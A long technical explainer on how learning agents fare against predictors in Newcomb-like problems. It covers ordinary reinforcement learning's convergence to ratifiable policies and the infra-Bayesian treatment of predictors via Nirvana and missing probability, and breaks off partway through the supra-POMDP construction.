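# When a Learning Agent Can Reach the Best Payoff Against a Predictor: Infra-Bayesian Learnability and Pseudocausality

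## Newcomb's problem as a repeated learning task

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. It is named after the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and always holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take only Box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor, usually called Omega, forecasts the choice and puts the million in Box B if and only if it expects the agent to one-box.

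| | Omega expects one-boxing | Omega expects two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either column. But if Omega's forecasts are always right, only two of the four cells can occur, so one-boxers get $1 million and two-boxers get $1,000. The main decision theories disagree about which choice is rational.

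- An agent that follows causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. The contents of Box B are already settled, so it takes both boxes.
- An agent that follows evidential decision theory ranks actions by the payoff it should expect given that it takes them. One-boxing is evidence of a full box, so it one-boxes.
- An agent that follows updateless decision theory, or the closely related functional decision theory, picks the policy that looks best before any observation, with the predictor's response to that policy counted in. It one-boxes.

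That dispute concerns a single game whose rules the agent knows. A learning agent instead plays the game repeatedly and has to work out from its own record what the boxes' contents depend on. Infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced in 2020, deals with many problems of this kind. When a condition called pseudocausality holds, the theory guarantees that an agent can reach the payoff of the best policy.

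### Environments that respond to actions, and environments that respond to policies

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible sequence of observations. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and observing what follows, normally can't represent a predictor that reads the agent's policy. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) describes the environment as a function that takes the history so far and the latest action and returns a probability for each possible next observation. The inputs don't include what the agent would have done in other situations.

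*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) scales down Newcomb's payoffs so that Box B contains 10 when full and 0 when empty, and two-boxing adds 1 in either case. Let the agent one-box with probability p, and suppose first that a machine observes the action and then fills Box B only if the agent one-boxed. One-boxing then yields 10 and two-boxing yields 1, so the agent's expected payoff is 10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p.

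Suppose instead that a predictor reads p and fills the box with probability p before the agent makes its random choice. One-boxing then pays 10p on average, and two-boxing pays 10p + 1. The overall average is p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 1), which again comes to 1 + 9p. Every policy therefore earns the same average with the predictor as with the machine, and the best policy in both cases is always to one-box. But with the machine, one-boxing rounds pay 9 more than two-boxing rounds, while with the predictor, two-boxing rounds pay 1 more on average, whatever p is, even though every increase in p raises the overall average. An agent that scores each action can therefore make a mistake that an agent that scores each policy would avoid.

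The infra-Bayesian literature mostly works with policies that do not randomise. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa, 2020) treats a random choice as a deterministic decision to consult a random-number generator in the environment, where it may be biased or a predictor may be able to read it. Under this convention p is 0 or 1, and the machine and the predictor in the example become indistinguishable. Policy-dependence returns when the agent observes something before acting, because the predictor can then respond to what the agent would do after an observation that never arrives.

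A Newcombian problem generalizes Newcomb's problem. It includes a function that takes the agent's whole policy and the observations so far and returns the probability of each next observation. It also assigns every outcome a loss between 0 and 1, where lower is better. The optimal loss, L*, is the lowest expected loss that any policy gets when the predictor predicts that policy correctly.

### What changes when the agent must learn the rules

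In the philosophical version of Newcomb's problem, the agent knows everything about the set-up except the contents of Box B. Aryal and colleagues likewise gave their simulated agent the payoff matrix and the predictor's accuracy, and they write that "there is nothing to be learned". The only question left is how the agent should reason from the rules it already has.

In the learning version, the agent isn't told the rules and starts with a class of hypotheses about them. For example, the contents of Box B might depend on a forecast, a coin flip or the day of the week. The agent plays many episodes, each a complete run of the problem, and its only evidence is the record of its own actions and observations. Its policy covers the whole series, so its actions in one episode can depend on what happened in earlier ones. At the start of each episode, this overall policy and the history so far determine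 a policy for that episode, and Omega predicts that single-episode policy. If the agent changes its single-episode policy from one episode to the next, Omega's predictions change with it.

No learner can be expected to play well from the first move, so success is defined in terms of regret, the gap between what the agent gets and what the best policy would have got. For a repeated Newcombian problem, regret is the agent's expected loss per episode minus L*. The loss can be averaged evenly over n episodes as n grows, or episode k can be given weight (1 − γ)γ^k as the discount factor γ approaches 1, so that distant episodes count nearly as much as early ones. Gelb illustrates regret with a bird and three levers that release seeds with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. If a miss counts as a loss of 1, a bird that always presses the worst lever has an expected loss of 0.7. The best possible is 0.1,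 so its regret is 0.6. A bird that presses the lever with the best record, but keeps testing the others less and less often, brings its regret towards zero without knowing the probabilities beforehand.

A class of hypotheses is learnable if one agent's regret goes to zero on every member as the horizon grows, though the agent may use a different policy for each value of γ. Even a class of two hypotheses can be unlearnable. In an example Gelb takes from Marcus Hutter, going left on the first move leads to heaven, with loss 0 forever, and going right leads to hell, with loss 1 forever. She pairs it with its mirror image. An agent that knew which of the two it was in would have no regret, but no agent can do well in both, because the first move determines all later losses and the agent must make it before it has any evidence about which direction is better. Restarting the environment each episode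 removes such traps, since one bad episode out of n adds at most 1/n to the mean loss.

Even with fresh starts, an agent may be unable to learn which rules it is playing under. Suppose two sets of rules differ only in what follows an observation that the agent's current policy never brings about. The agent's record will be the same under both, however long it plays, and it may have to change its policy and lose some payoff before it sees any difference. When there is a predictor, whether that observation occurs may depend on how the agent would respond to it.

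### Five related problems

Five more problems recur in this literature. In each, Omega or its counterpart predicts the agent's policy, and in all but the last it predicts perfectly.

In the XOR blackmail problem, a house has termites with probability 1%, and termites do $1 million of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether the house has termites and can predict the owner sends a letter in only two cases: either there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. An owner whose policy is to pay therefore gets the letter in the 99% of cases without termites, while one whose policy is to refuse gets it only in the 1% of cases with them. A follower of evidential decision theory pays because paying is evidence that there are no termites, while a follower of causal decision theory refuses because paying does not remove termites.

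In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if and only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. (Kosoy used a prize of $1 million when she described the problem on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP in 2021.) Once the coin has come up heads, paying only loses the agent money, so agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse. Kosoy pointed out on the podcast that these agents would choose to commit to paying before the toss if they could. An updateless agent pays without needing to commit first.

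**Transparent Newcomb, empty-box version.** Both boxes are now transparent, so the agent sees whether Box B is full before it acts. A policy specifies an action for each case, written as (action on empty box, action on full box), so there are four policies. Omega leaves Box B empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would two-box if it saw the box empty.

In the **full-box version of transparent Newcomb**, the boxes are the same, but Omega puts the million in Box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box if it saw Box B full.

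In the **noisy full-box version of transparent Newcomb**, Omega follows the full-box rule, except that when it predicts the agent would two-box on seeing a full box, it still puts the million in with probability ε, where 0 < ε < 0.999.

In the transparent problems, an agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes whatever it sees. Evidential decision theory gives no defined answer when the agent must condition on an event of probability zero, and a perfect predictor can easily produce such events. Under the full-box rule, for example, an agent certain to take both boxes when it sees a full one never sees a full one. Functional decision theory leads to the best policy in all six problems, but it is a theory of how an agent should choose when it already knows the rules.

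The formal treatment rescales the money in each problem to a loss between 0 and 1. The values below are rounded to three places.

| Problem | Loss for each outcome |
|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000: 0; $1,000: 1 |
| XOR blackmail | no loss of money: 0; −$1,000: 0.001; −$1,000,000: 1 |
| Counterfactual mugging | $10,000: 0; $0: 0.990; −$100: 1 |
| Transparent, empty-box | $1,001,000: 0; $1,000,000: 0.001; $1,000: 1 |
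| Transparent, full-box | $1,000,000: 0; $1,000: 0.999; $0: 1 |
| Transparent, noisy full-box | $1,001,000: 0; $1,000,000: 0.001; $1,000: 0.999; $0: 1 |

Some rows omit payoffs that a correct prediction rules out, such as $1,001,000 in the original problem.

### Realizability, and why a predictor strains it

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis it considers, and updates those probabilities on evidence. The usual guarantees for such a learner assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among its hypotheses. If it is, and the prior gives it any weight, the learner's predictions about the course it follows come to match what happens. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) shows what can go wrong without realizability, using a learner that assumes a sequence of coin flips comes from a coin of unknown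 bias. After h heads in n flips, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips in fact alternate, it settles on one half, which is wrong but tolerable. If they come in runs of doubling length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on), then at the end of each long run the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that won't appear in the next run, and its predictions don't improve with more flips.

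Realizability is hard to achieve with a predictor, because an agent cannot hold a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has. Gelb argues that if Omega has a perfect model of an agent named Bob, then Bob cannot have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would include a perfect model of himself. Kosoy gave Filan a related reason, which is that anyone who hears a forecast of their own action may do the opposite. On her account, problems with predictors are a special case of non-realizability.

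Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no, and asks Bob one of them. Bob may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. He wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. He assumes that his bet doesn't influence the true answer, so whatever he believes about how Omega chooses the question, he thinks one of the two answers has at least an even chance of being right and expects to gain at least 5 cents on average by betting on it. But Omega knows the answers, foresees how Bob would bet on each question, and asks one he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so his average result is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round.

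A reader of Gelb's essay questioned whether computation is the central issue, replying that a learner can sometimes distinguish hypotheses it cannot compute. Suppose a learner knows that a function gives either the size of every graph's largest clique (a set of points all joined to one another) or the size of its largest independent set (a set of points with no joins between them). Both are infeasible to calculate in general, but the learner can find out which one the function gives by querying a single graph in which every pair of points is joined. Another commenter agreed but thought such cases contrived, and doubted that any hypothesis class one could write down and feasibly learn would contain an exact description of the real universe.

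The objection is somewhat persuasive for the six problems above. Omega's rule in Newcomb's problem is short enough to state in a sentence, but an ordinary class of environments leaves it out because every hypothesis in the class takes actions as input, while the rule takes a policy. Diffractor and Vanessa faced the same mismatch when they tried to fit predictors into a theory built from ordinary environments. Their workaround relies on hypotheses that are sets of environments, with each set judged by its worst member.

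### Where infra-Bayesianism came from

Kosoy and Appel published the first posts in August 2020, after about five months of joint work. Kosoy was then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research organisation. By their account, Kosoy came up with almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel wrote the text and turned the proof sketches into full proofs. They first planned only to tidy up Kosoy's earlier posts on "incomplete models", which predict some features of a sequence and leave the rest open, but the project grew beyond that when the mathematics in those posts turned out not to work. It aimed first at a theory of reinforcement learning that does not assume realizability, rather than at predictors.

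Statisticians and economists had already studied sets of probability distributions for decades under the name of imprecise probability. According to *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021), Kosoy and Appel came across the main works only after finishing most of their research, and those works do not address the decision-theoretic questions. Kosoy told Filan that updateless decision theory had no full mathematical definition until infra-Bayesianism supplied one, and that the new theory solves the Newcomb-like problems "or at least a very large class" of them.

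The 2020 posts are difficult to read, and their notation is now obsolete. A note at the top of the first post refers newcomers to *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a sequence that Gelb began in May 2025. The sequence rebuilds the theory from ordinary reinforcement learning and treats Newcombian problems as tasks that an agent faces repeatedly.

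## What ordinary reinforcement learning converges to against a predictor

Many standard reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate the reward from each action and favour the actions with the highest estimates. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) shows what such algorithms can learn when the environment responds to the agent's policy as well as to its actions.

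One of their examples is a self-driving car. Suppose the car picks a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each day. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both, and the careful days presumably have fewer accidents but somewhat longer travel times. But if drivers learn that cars of this type rarely take risks, they may cut them off or refuse them right of way. Careful driving then becomes slower and loses some of its safety benefit. The daily experiment misses this effect of a reputation for careful driving because it only measures the effect of driving carefully for a day.

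### Decision processes that take the policy as an input

Bell and colleagues model such cases as Newcomblike decision processes. Each has states, actions, a discount factor γ, and rules for the next state and the reward. Both rules depend on the current state, the action and the agent's whole policy, which here gives a probability for each action in each state. If the rules don't depend on the policy, the model reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. Most of their results assume continuity, meaning that a small change in the policy makes only a small change in the probability of each outcome. They consider this realistic because an environment that has no access to the exact probabilities in an agent's code can still estimate them by sampling.

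The learners they study are value-based. Such a learner keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the discounted future reward from taking a in s. In Q-learning, the best-known algorithm of this kind, the learner receives a reward r, arrives in a new state s′ and updates the entry with a learning rate λ:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − λ) Q(s, a) + λ (r + γ × the highest entry for s′)

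The learner also needs a rule for choosing actions. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it tries another. A softmax learner gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/temperature), so it explores widely while the temperature is high and settles on the actions with the highest entries as the temperature falls. With either rule, the table has an entry for each action but none for the policy as a whole.

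### Action values and policy values with an imperfect predictor

The difference matters in the scaled-down Newcomb's problem of Aryal and colleagues, where one-boxing pays 10 if Omega expects it and 0 if not, and two-boxing pays 11 or 1. Let the agent one-box with probability p, and let Omega have accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. Omega reads p but doesn't see the agent's actual choice, and it expects one-boxing with probability

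f = αp + (1 − α)(1 − p) = (1 − α) + (2α − 1)p.

One-boxing is then worth 10f on average, and two-boxing is worth 11f + 1 × (1 − f) = 10f + 1. Two-boxing is therefore worth exactly 1 more for every p and every α.

The value of the policy is the average of the two, weighted by how often the agent takes each:

V(p) = p × 10f + (1 − p)(10f + 1) = 10f + 1 − p = (11 − 10α) + (20α − 11)p.

This rises with p when 20α − 11 is positive, that is, when α exceeds 0.55. Above that accuracy the best policy is always to one-box, and below it always to two-box. At exactly 0.55 every policy earns 5.5. With α = 0.9, for example, a committed one-boxer averages 9 and a committed two-boxer averages 2. (The agent that Aryal and colleagues built compares whole policies, and it chose correctly on both sides of the threshold.)

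### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues use ratifiability, a notion from philosophical decision theory, to describe the policies a value-based learner can converge to. Their definition uses q_π(a | s), the true expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s while the agent's policy is π. A policy π is strongly ratifiable if, in every state, each action it takes with positive probability has the highest q_π of the available actions. Roughly, an agent that knows it follows the policy has no reason to prefer any other action.

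In the example above, always one-boxing is not ratifiable. With a perfect predictor, two-boxing would yield 11 under that policy, while one-boxing yields 10. No mixed policy is ratifiable either, because it sometimes one-boxes, which yields 1 less than two-boxing. The only ratifiable policy is to always two-box, which yields 1, while the best policy yields 10.

Their main theorem concerns learners that are greedy in the limit, meaning that the probability of taking an action with a clearly inferior entry goes to zero. The learner's entries must also become accurate if its policy converges. If such a learner's policy does converge, the limit is strongly ratifiable in every state that the agent visits infinitely often. To see why, suppose the policy converges to a limit under which some action is worse than the best one by an amount δ. Once the entries are accurate enough, the two actions'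 entries differ by at least δ/2, so a greedy learner stops taking the worse action and the limit policy can't include it.

The theorem covers Q-learning and its variants SARSA and Expected SARSA in continuous decision processes, as long as the learner tries every action infinitely often and its learning rates shrink suitably. If the learner stops exploring, the actions it still takes must be equally good, but the ones it has dropped can have any value. Every deterministic policy meets this weaker condition, so a learner that stops trying two-boxing early can settle on one-boxing.

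Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires ratifiability, and ratifiability is a poor guide to payoff. In one coordination game, the agent faces an opponent who draws from the same policy, and they earn 2 each if both play a, 1 each if both play b, and nothing otherwise. Always playing a, always playing b, and playing a with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, but the last earns only 2/3 on average. In another case, the best policy fails even the weaker condition. The agent takes the first of two actions with probability x. The second action pays −100(x − 1/2)², and the first pays 1 more. The best policy sets x to 101/200, because beyond that point the penalty for moving away from an even mixture grows faster than the gain from taking the better action more often. A value-based learner can't stay there, since its table gives the first action a higher value.

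### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that every continuous decision process of this kind has a strongly ratifiable policy, but a learner may still fail to reach it. In Death in Damascus, a problem from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to whichever city he predicts the agent will be in. The reward is 10 for surviving and 0 for dying. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to flip a fair coin, which gives an average reward of 5. An ε-greedy learner always favours one city, so it never mixes evenly and its policy can't converge. Its average reward also falls towards 0 as ε shrinks, because Death nearly always goes to the city the learner currently favours.

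Softmax learners can mix, and they often do better. The paper's main experiment uses an asymmetric version of the problem in which an agent that meets Death in Aleppo still gets 5. The best policy, again the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which earns about 6.67. The temperature after n rounds was n^(−c), so a larger c meant faster cooling. Bell and colleagues ran the learner 20,000 times for each value of c on a grid, and 510,000 times for each value on a finer grid between 0.5 and 0.55. They counted a run as a success if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds. A learner stuck on Aleppo would value it at about 5. The learner reliably found the mixture when cooling was slow enough, and the success rate had a recurring kink at c = 0.5.

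Slow cooling does not always make a softmax learner converge. In the Repellor Problem, which has three actions, the only ratifiable policy is to mix evenly, but a softmax learner that comes close to the even mixture tends to move away from it. There is a proof that its policy almost surely never converges. The same is suspected, but not proved, of a rock-paper-scissors game in which the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss, and the opponent plays each move as often as the agent does. In five simulated runs of that game with ε fixed at 0.01, an ε-greedy learner kept switching between moves in cycles of growing length, so that even the overall share of each move showed no sign of settling.

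### What the predictor tracks

Kosoy has argued that almost any reasonable reinforcement-learning algorithm converges to one-boxing when it plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly with opaque boxes, though such algorithms fail in counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports an early experiment consistent with the one-boxing claim, in which SARSA, with an exploration rate of 0.1, learned the choice that maximises expected utility in a version of Newcomb's problem. But by the theorem above, a learner that keeps exploring can settle only on two-boxing.

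The two claims concern different predictors. Suppose Omega forecasts the agent's actual choice in each round with accuracy α, including choices made at random to explore. One-boxing is then worth 10α, and two-boxing is worth 11(1 − α) + α = 11 − 10α. Neither value depends on p, so the problem is an ordinary bandit, and a value-based learner finds the better action. One-boxing is better when 10α > 11 − 10α, which again means α > 0.55. As with a perfect predictor, a given policy earns the same average against either predictor, and only the agent's record differs.

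Suppose a learning agent faces a perfect predictor, Omega, and one-boxes 99% of the time but two-boxes the rest to see what happens. If Omega foresees each actual choice, it leaves Box B empty exactly when the agent two-boxes, so two-boxing pays 1. If Omega reads only the probability, Box B is full in 99% of the two-boxing rounds, so two-boxing pays 10.9 on average, against 9.9 for one-boxing. The agent learns to one-box in the first case and to two-box in the second.

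Bell and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote. They note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem the predictor forecasts the action itself and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, so an ordinary Markov decision process can model them. They chose a predictor that forecasts the action probabilities because they find it more realistic for AI systems, which can act pseudo-randomly while anyone who knows their code can work out those probabilities. The distinction disappears for the deterministic policies used in the infra-Bayesian literature. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* confirms that this literature's model of the opaque problem is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which one-boxing leads to a full box. Kosoy likewise treats a predictor that responds to a probability as a harder variant, because the agent has trouble discovering the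 dependence from experience.

So there is no contradiction. The theorem limits where a policy can converge, but a learner can one-box almost all the time without its policy converging. One example is an ε-greedy learner that explores less and less often but never stops, and that values each action at the average of all the rewards it has received for it. Omega is perfect but sees only the learner's action probabilities. While the learner favours one-boxing, it gets about 10 for one-boxing and about 11 for its rare experiments with two-boxing. Eventually the average for two-boxing passes 10 and the learner switches. Omega then expects two-boxing, so two-boxing pays about 1, and within a round or two its average falls back below 10. The learner returns to one-boxing and the cycle repeats. Over time, about nine in ten two-boxing rounds pay 11 and the rest pay 1, which keeps the average near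 10. As exploration becomes rarer, the share of one-boxing rounds approaches 1.

This outcome depends on how the learner starts. If it favours two-boxing early on, it gets about 1 from two-boxing and close to 0 when it experiments with one-boxing, so it may never switch. Bell and colleagues' results on long-run frequencies allow the one-boxing outcome, since an action that looks better in experiments can still fall to frequency zero if it yields less when the agent takes it consistently.

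### Why a learner refuses the mugger

In counterfactual mugging, changing what the predictor tracks doesn't rescue the learner. Let r be the probability that the agent pays $100 when the coin lands heads. Tails then brings $10,000 with probability r, so the policy is worth

½ × (−$100 × r) + ½ × ($10,000 × r) = $4,950 × r

per episode. The best policy is always to pay.

A value-based learner that treats its latest observation as the state has separate entries for heads and tails. When the coin lands heads, it records −$100 under "heads, pay" if it pays and $0 under "heads, refuse" if it refuses. The $10,000 arrives only when the coin lands tails, so the learner credits it to the tails state, where it has no decision to make, and never to "heads, pay". Including the discounted value of later episodes doesn't help, because a single payment doesn't change the policy, so that value is the same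 for both entries. Refusing therefore keeps a $100 advantage, and the learner learns to refuse and earns nothing, while a policy of paying would average $4,950. Its loss is 0.990 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an optimal loss of 0.5.

Even if Omega could foresee the agent's random exploration, and paid out on tails exactly when the agent would have paid on heads in that episode, the learner would have no record of having paid, because the coin didn't land heads. In the opaque Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the learner can connect its action to the reward that depends on the prediction of that action, because both always occur in the same episode.

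The type of predictor also matters in XOR blackmail, but in the opposite direction from Newcomb's problem. If the blackmailer foresees the owner's actual response, the owner who pays after a letter never has termites and loses $1,000, while the owner who ignores a letter always has termites and loses $1 million. A learner that compares these outcomes learns to pay. But termites arrive 1% of the time under either policy, so paying costs $10,990 per episode on average and refusing costs $10,000. If the blackmailer knows only the probability of payment, the chance of termites given a letter is the same whether or not the owner then pays. Refusing therefore saves $1,000 after any letter, which makes it the only ratifiable response as well as the best one.

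The table assumes a perfect predictor and gives the policy that a persistently exploring learner can settle on in each case, if it settles on one.

| Problem | Best policy | Predictor foresees the actual action | Predictor reads only the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, opaque box | one-box | one-box | two-box |
| Counterfactual mugging | pay | refuse | refuse |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | pay | refuse |

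Kosoy's three verdicts hold for a predictor that foresees the actual action, including exploration. If the predictor reads only the probabilities, the verdicts on Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail swap. Counterfactual mugging is the only problem the learner fails with both predictors. To pay, an agent must still count the tails branch after seeing heads, as the infra-Bayesian update makes it do. Learners that assign values to whole policies can also find the best policy among those they try, because the average over many episodes includes both outcomes of the coin toss.

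## How an infra-Bayesian hypothesis represents a predictor

Kosoy and Appel fit a predictor into environments that respond only to actions by treating the prediction as something the agent doesn't know about its environment. They score each policy by its worst case and set the losses so that a false prediction is normally not the worst case.

### Worst-case evaluation

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of environments with no probabilities assigned to its members, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. Suppose an agent observes an endless string of bits and believes only that every odd-numbered bit is 0. A Bayesian agent would also need probabilities for the even-numbered bits, even if it treated them as fair coin flips. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions in which the odd-numbered bits are 0, with no restriction on the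 even-numbered bits.

To score a policy π under a hypothesis E, the theory works out the expected loss of π in each environment e in the set and takes the largest:

worst-case loss of π = max over e in E of the expected loss of π in e.

The agent chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, which is the maximum expected loss over the environments in the set. If the real environment is in the set, the agent's expected loss can't exceed that maximum. The sources describe the maximum as the choice of an adversary called Murphy. Appel warned readers not to take the name literally, since Murphy only stands for the maximum in the formula.

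Aryal and colleagues give an example with two levers. Lever 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and lever 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities can change every round in a way the agent doesn't understand, so it can't learn from past rounds. In the worst environment the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4, so an infra-Bayesian agent always pulls lever 2 and can count on an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent needs a prior over the values in these ranges, and its choice depends on that prior. If it is certain that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, it pulls lever 1, which may pay out only 0.3 of the time. With a uniform prior, it pulls lever 2.

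The infra-Bayesian agent in this example never learns anything, because its hypothesis doesn't connect one round to the next. Other hypotheses do, as in one of two versions of a coin-betting game that Appel contrasted. In that version, the adversary must fix the coin's bias before the first flip, so the agent can estimate the bias from the record and soon bets well. In the other, the adversary can choose a new bias for every flip, which makes the record useless, and no betting strategy helps.

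An agent can also hold several hypotheses and give them ordinary prior weights. Its score for a policy is the weighted average of the policy's worst-case losses under each hypothesis. For example, an agent might give 95% weight to a hypothesis that describes a normal lever game and 5% to one that allows anything to happen, including a fatal meteor strike. The meteor hypothesis adds 0.05 × 1 to the loss of every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best. A reader objected that people don't choose plans by how well those plans would turn out if they had a stroke in the next few seconds. Kosoy replied that the prior can include a hypothesis that caps the chance of a stroke, and that the agent would learn this hypothesis and plan accordingly.

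### One environment for each prediction

The theory takes the maximum separately for each policy, so the worst environment can depend on the agent's whole policy, even though each environment in the set responds only to actions. Diffractor and Vanessa use this dependence to represent Omega.

The hypothesis is built from a rule that takes the agent's policy as an input, such as "fill Box B if the policy is to one-box". The hypothesis is the set containing one copy of this rule for every policy that Omega might predict, with the input fixed to that policy. Each copy is an ordinary environment with a hard-coded policy, which serves as Omega's prediction. The adversary chooses among the copies.

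Newcomb's problem with an opaque box has two policies, so the hypothesis contains two environments: one where the hard-coded policy is to one-box and Box B is full, and one where it is to two-box and Box B is empty. With nothing added, an agent using this hypothesis wrongly takes both boxes, because the worst environment for either policy is the one with the empty box, where one-boxing yields $0 and two-boxing yields $1,000. The hypothesis allows an agent to one-box and find Box B empty, which can't happen if Omega is always right. The encoding therefore has to give the adversary a reason to avoid false predictions.

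### Nirvana

In the 2020 version, an agent that deviates from the hard-coded policy immediately enters Nirvana, an imagined outcome with infinite reward. The adversary tries to minimize the agent's reward, so it avoids any environment in which the agent has a chance of reaching Nirvana.

| | Hard-coded policy: one-box | Hard-coded policy: two-box | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
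| Agent two-boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent now one-boxes. Neither environment reads its policy, but the worst environment for each policy is the one that predicts it correctly.

Infinite reward doesn't work with policies that randomise. If an agent tossed a coin to decide how many boxes to take, it would contradict either prediction half the time. Its expected reward would then be infinite whatever the adversary chose, and tossing a coin would seem better than one-boxing. This is partly why Diffractor and Vanessa consider only deterministic policies. They also require that, for every policy, the adversary can choose an environment that rules out Nirvana. Otherwise the agent would pursue an infinite reward that it never gets and ignore everything else.

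They also describe a milder version, in which Nirvana gives the maximum ordinary reward of 1 at every step from then on. They consider it mathematically cleaner and closer to learning theory, but it covers fewer problems because it works only if the agent gains more from Nirvana than it loses from the false prediction. This can fail when the agent is very unlikely to reach the situation Omega was wrong about, or reaches it only in the distant future.

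Offering the agent infinite reward for contradicting a false prediction doesn't rule out that prediction if the agent never gets a chance to contradict it, as can happen in the full-box version of transparent Newcomb.

### Missing probability

Gelb's 2025 formulation does not use Nirvana. Instead, if the agent deviates from the hard-coded policy, that course of events gets probability 0, and the remaining probabilities add up to less than 1.

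A contribution on a finite set of outcomes X is a function θ that gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, with a total of at most 1. If the total is exactly 1, θ is an ordinary probability distribution. If it is less, the shortfall is the probability of a logical contradiction, such as an agent doing something that a perfect predictor said it wouldn't do. The expected loss is the usual sum,

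E_θ[L] = Σ θ(x) L(x).

Suppose θ gives probability 0.6 to an outcome with loss 0.5 and 0.3 to an outcome with loss 1. The expected loss is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.6. The missing probability of 0.1 adds nothing to the sum, so it has the same effect as an outcome with loss 0, the lowest possible loss. An adversary that maximizes loss therefore gains nothing from a contradiction.

A supracontribution is a set Θ of contributions that satisfies four conditions:

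- It contains the zero contribution, which gives every outcome 0.
- It is closed, so it includes the limit of any convergent sequence of its members.
- It is convex, so it includes every weighted average of its members.
- It is downward closed, so if it contains θ, it also contains every contribution that gives each outcome no more than θ does.

The expected loss of a supracontribution is the largest expected loss of any member:

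E_Θ[L] = max over θ in Θ of E_θ[L].

The four conditions don't affect this maximum. An average of several contributions can't have a larger loss than the worst of them, and lowering the probabilities can only reduce the loss. One can therefore start with any non-empty set of contributions and add whatever the conditions require without changing any policy's score.

A supracontribution can also be seen as a fuzzy set of probability distributions, where a distribution's degree of membership can be anywhere from 0 to 1, rather than only 0 or 1 as in an ordinary set. The degree is the largest p in that range for which the supracontribution contains the distribution multiplied by p.

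Missing probability is a weaker deterrent than infinite reward. Suppose a policy has a loss of 0.2 when Omega predicts it correctly, and one false prediction would raise the loss to 0.7 but has a 1% chance of being contradicted by the agent. Infinite reward would deter the adversary from choosing that prediction even at 1%, but with missing probability its expected loss is still 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.693, so the adversary prefers it to the correct one. Repeating the problem gives the agent more chances to contradict the prediction. Each loss belongs to a complete history, so a contradiction in the fifth episode also removes that history's losses in the first four episodes from the expected loss.

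### From a Newcombian problem to a supra-POMDP

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a standard model of an environment with a hidden state. After each action, the next state is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the current state and the action, and the agent sees an observation that may reveal only part of the new state. In a supra-POMDP, each state and action lead to a supracontribution over next states instead of a single distribution, and the adversary chooses a member of that supracontribution.

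Gelb shows how to turn any Newcombian problem into a supra-POMDP. Let ν(o | π, h) be the probability that the next observation is o when Omega predicts the policy π and the agent has already observed h in the current episode.

A state is a pair (π, h), where π is a hard-coded policy and h is the observations so far. The agent sees only the latest observation, so it does not see the prediction π.

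At the start of an episode, h is empty and π is unconstrained. The initial supracontribution, Θ₀, contains every probability distribution over hard-coded policies, along with the scaled-down contributions that downward closure requires. The adversary may therefore choose a prediction at random, but this does not help it in a single episode, because the expected loss is an average of the losses from definite predictions and so cannot exceed the largest of them.

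When the agent takes action a in the state (π, h), what happens next depends on whether a matches the prediction and whether the episode is over.

- **The episode continues and a = π(h).** The hard-coded policy stays the same, and the state becomes (π, ho) with probability ν(o | π, h), where ho is h followed by o. The transition returns this distribution and everything below it.
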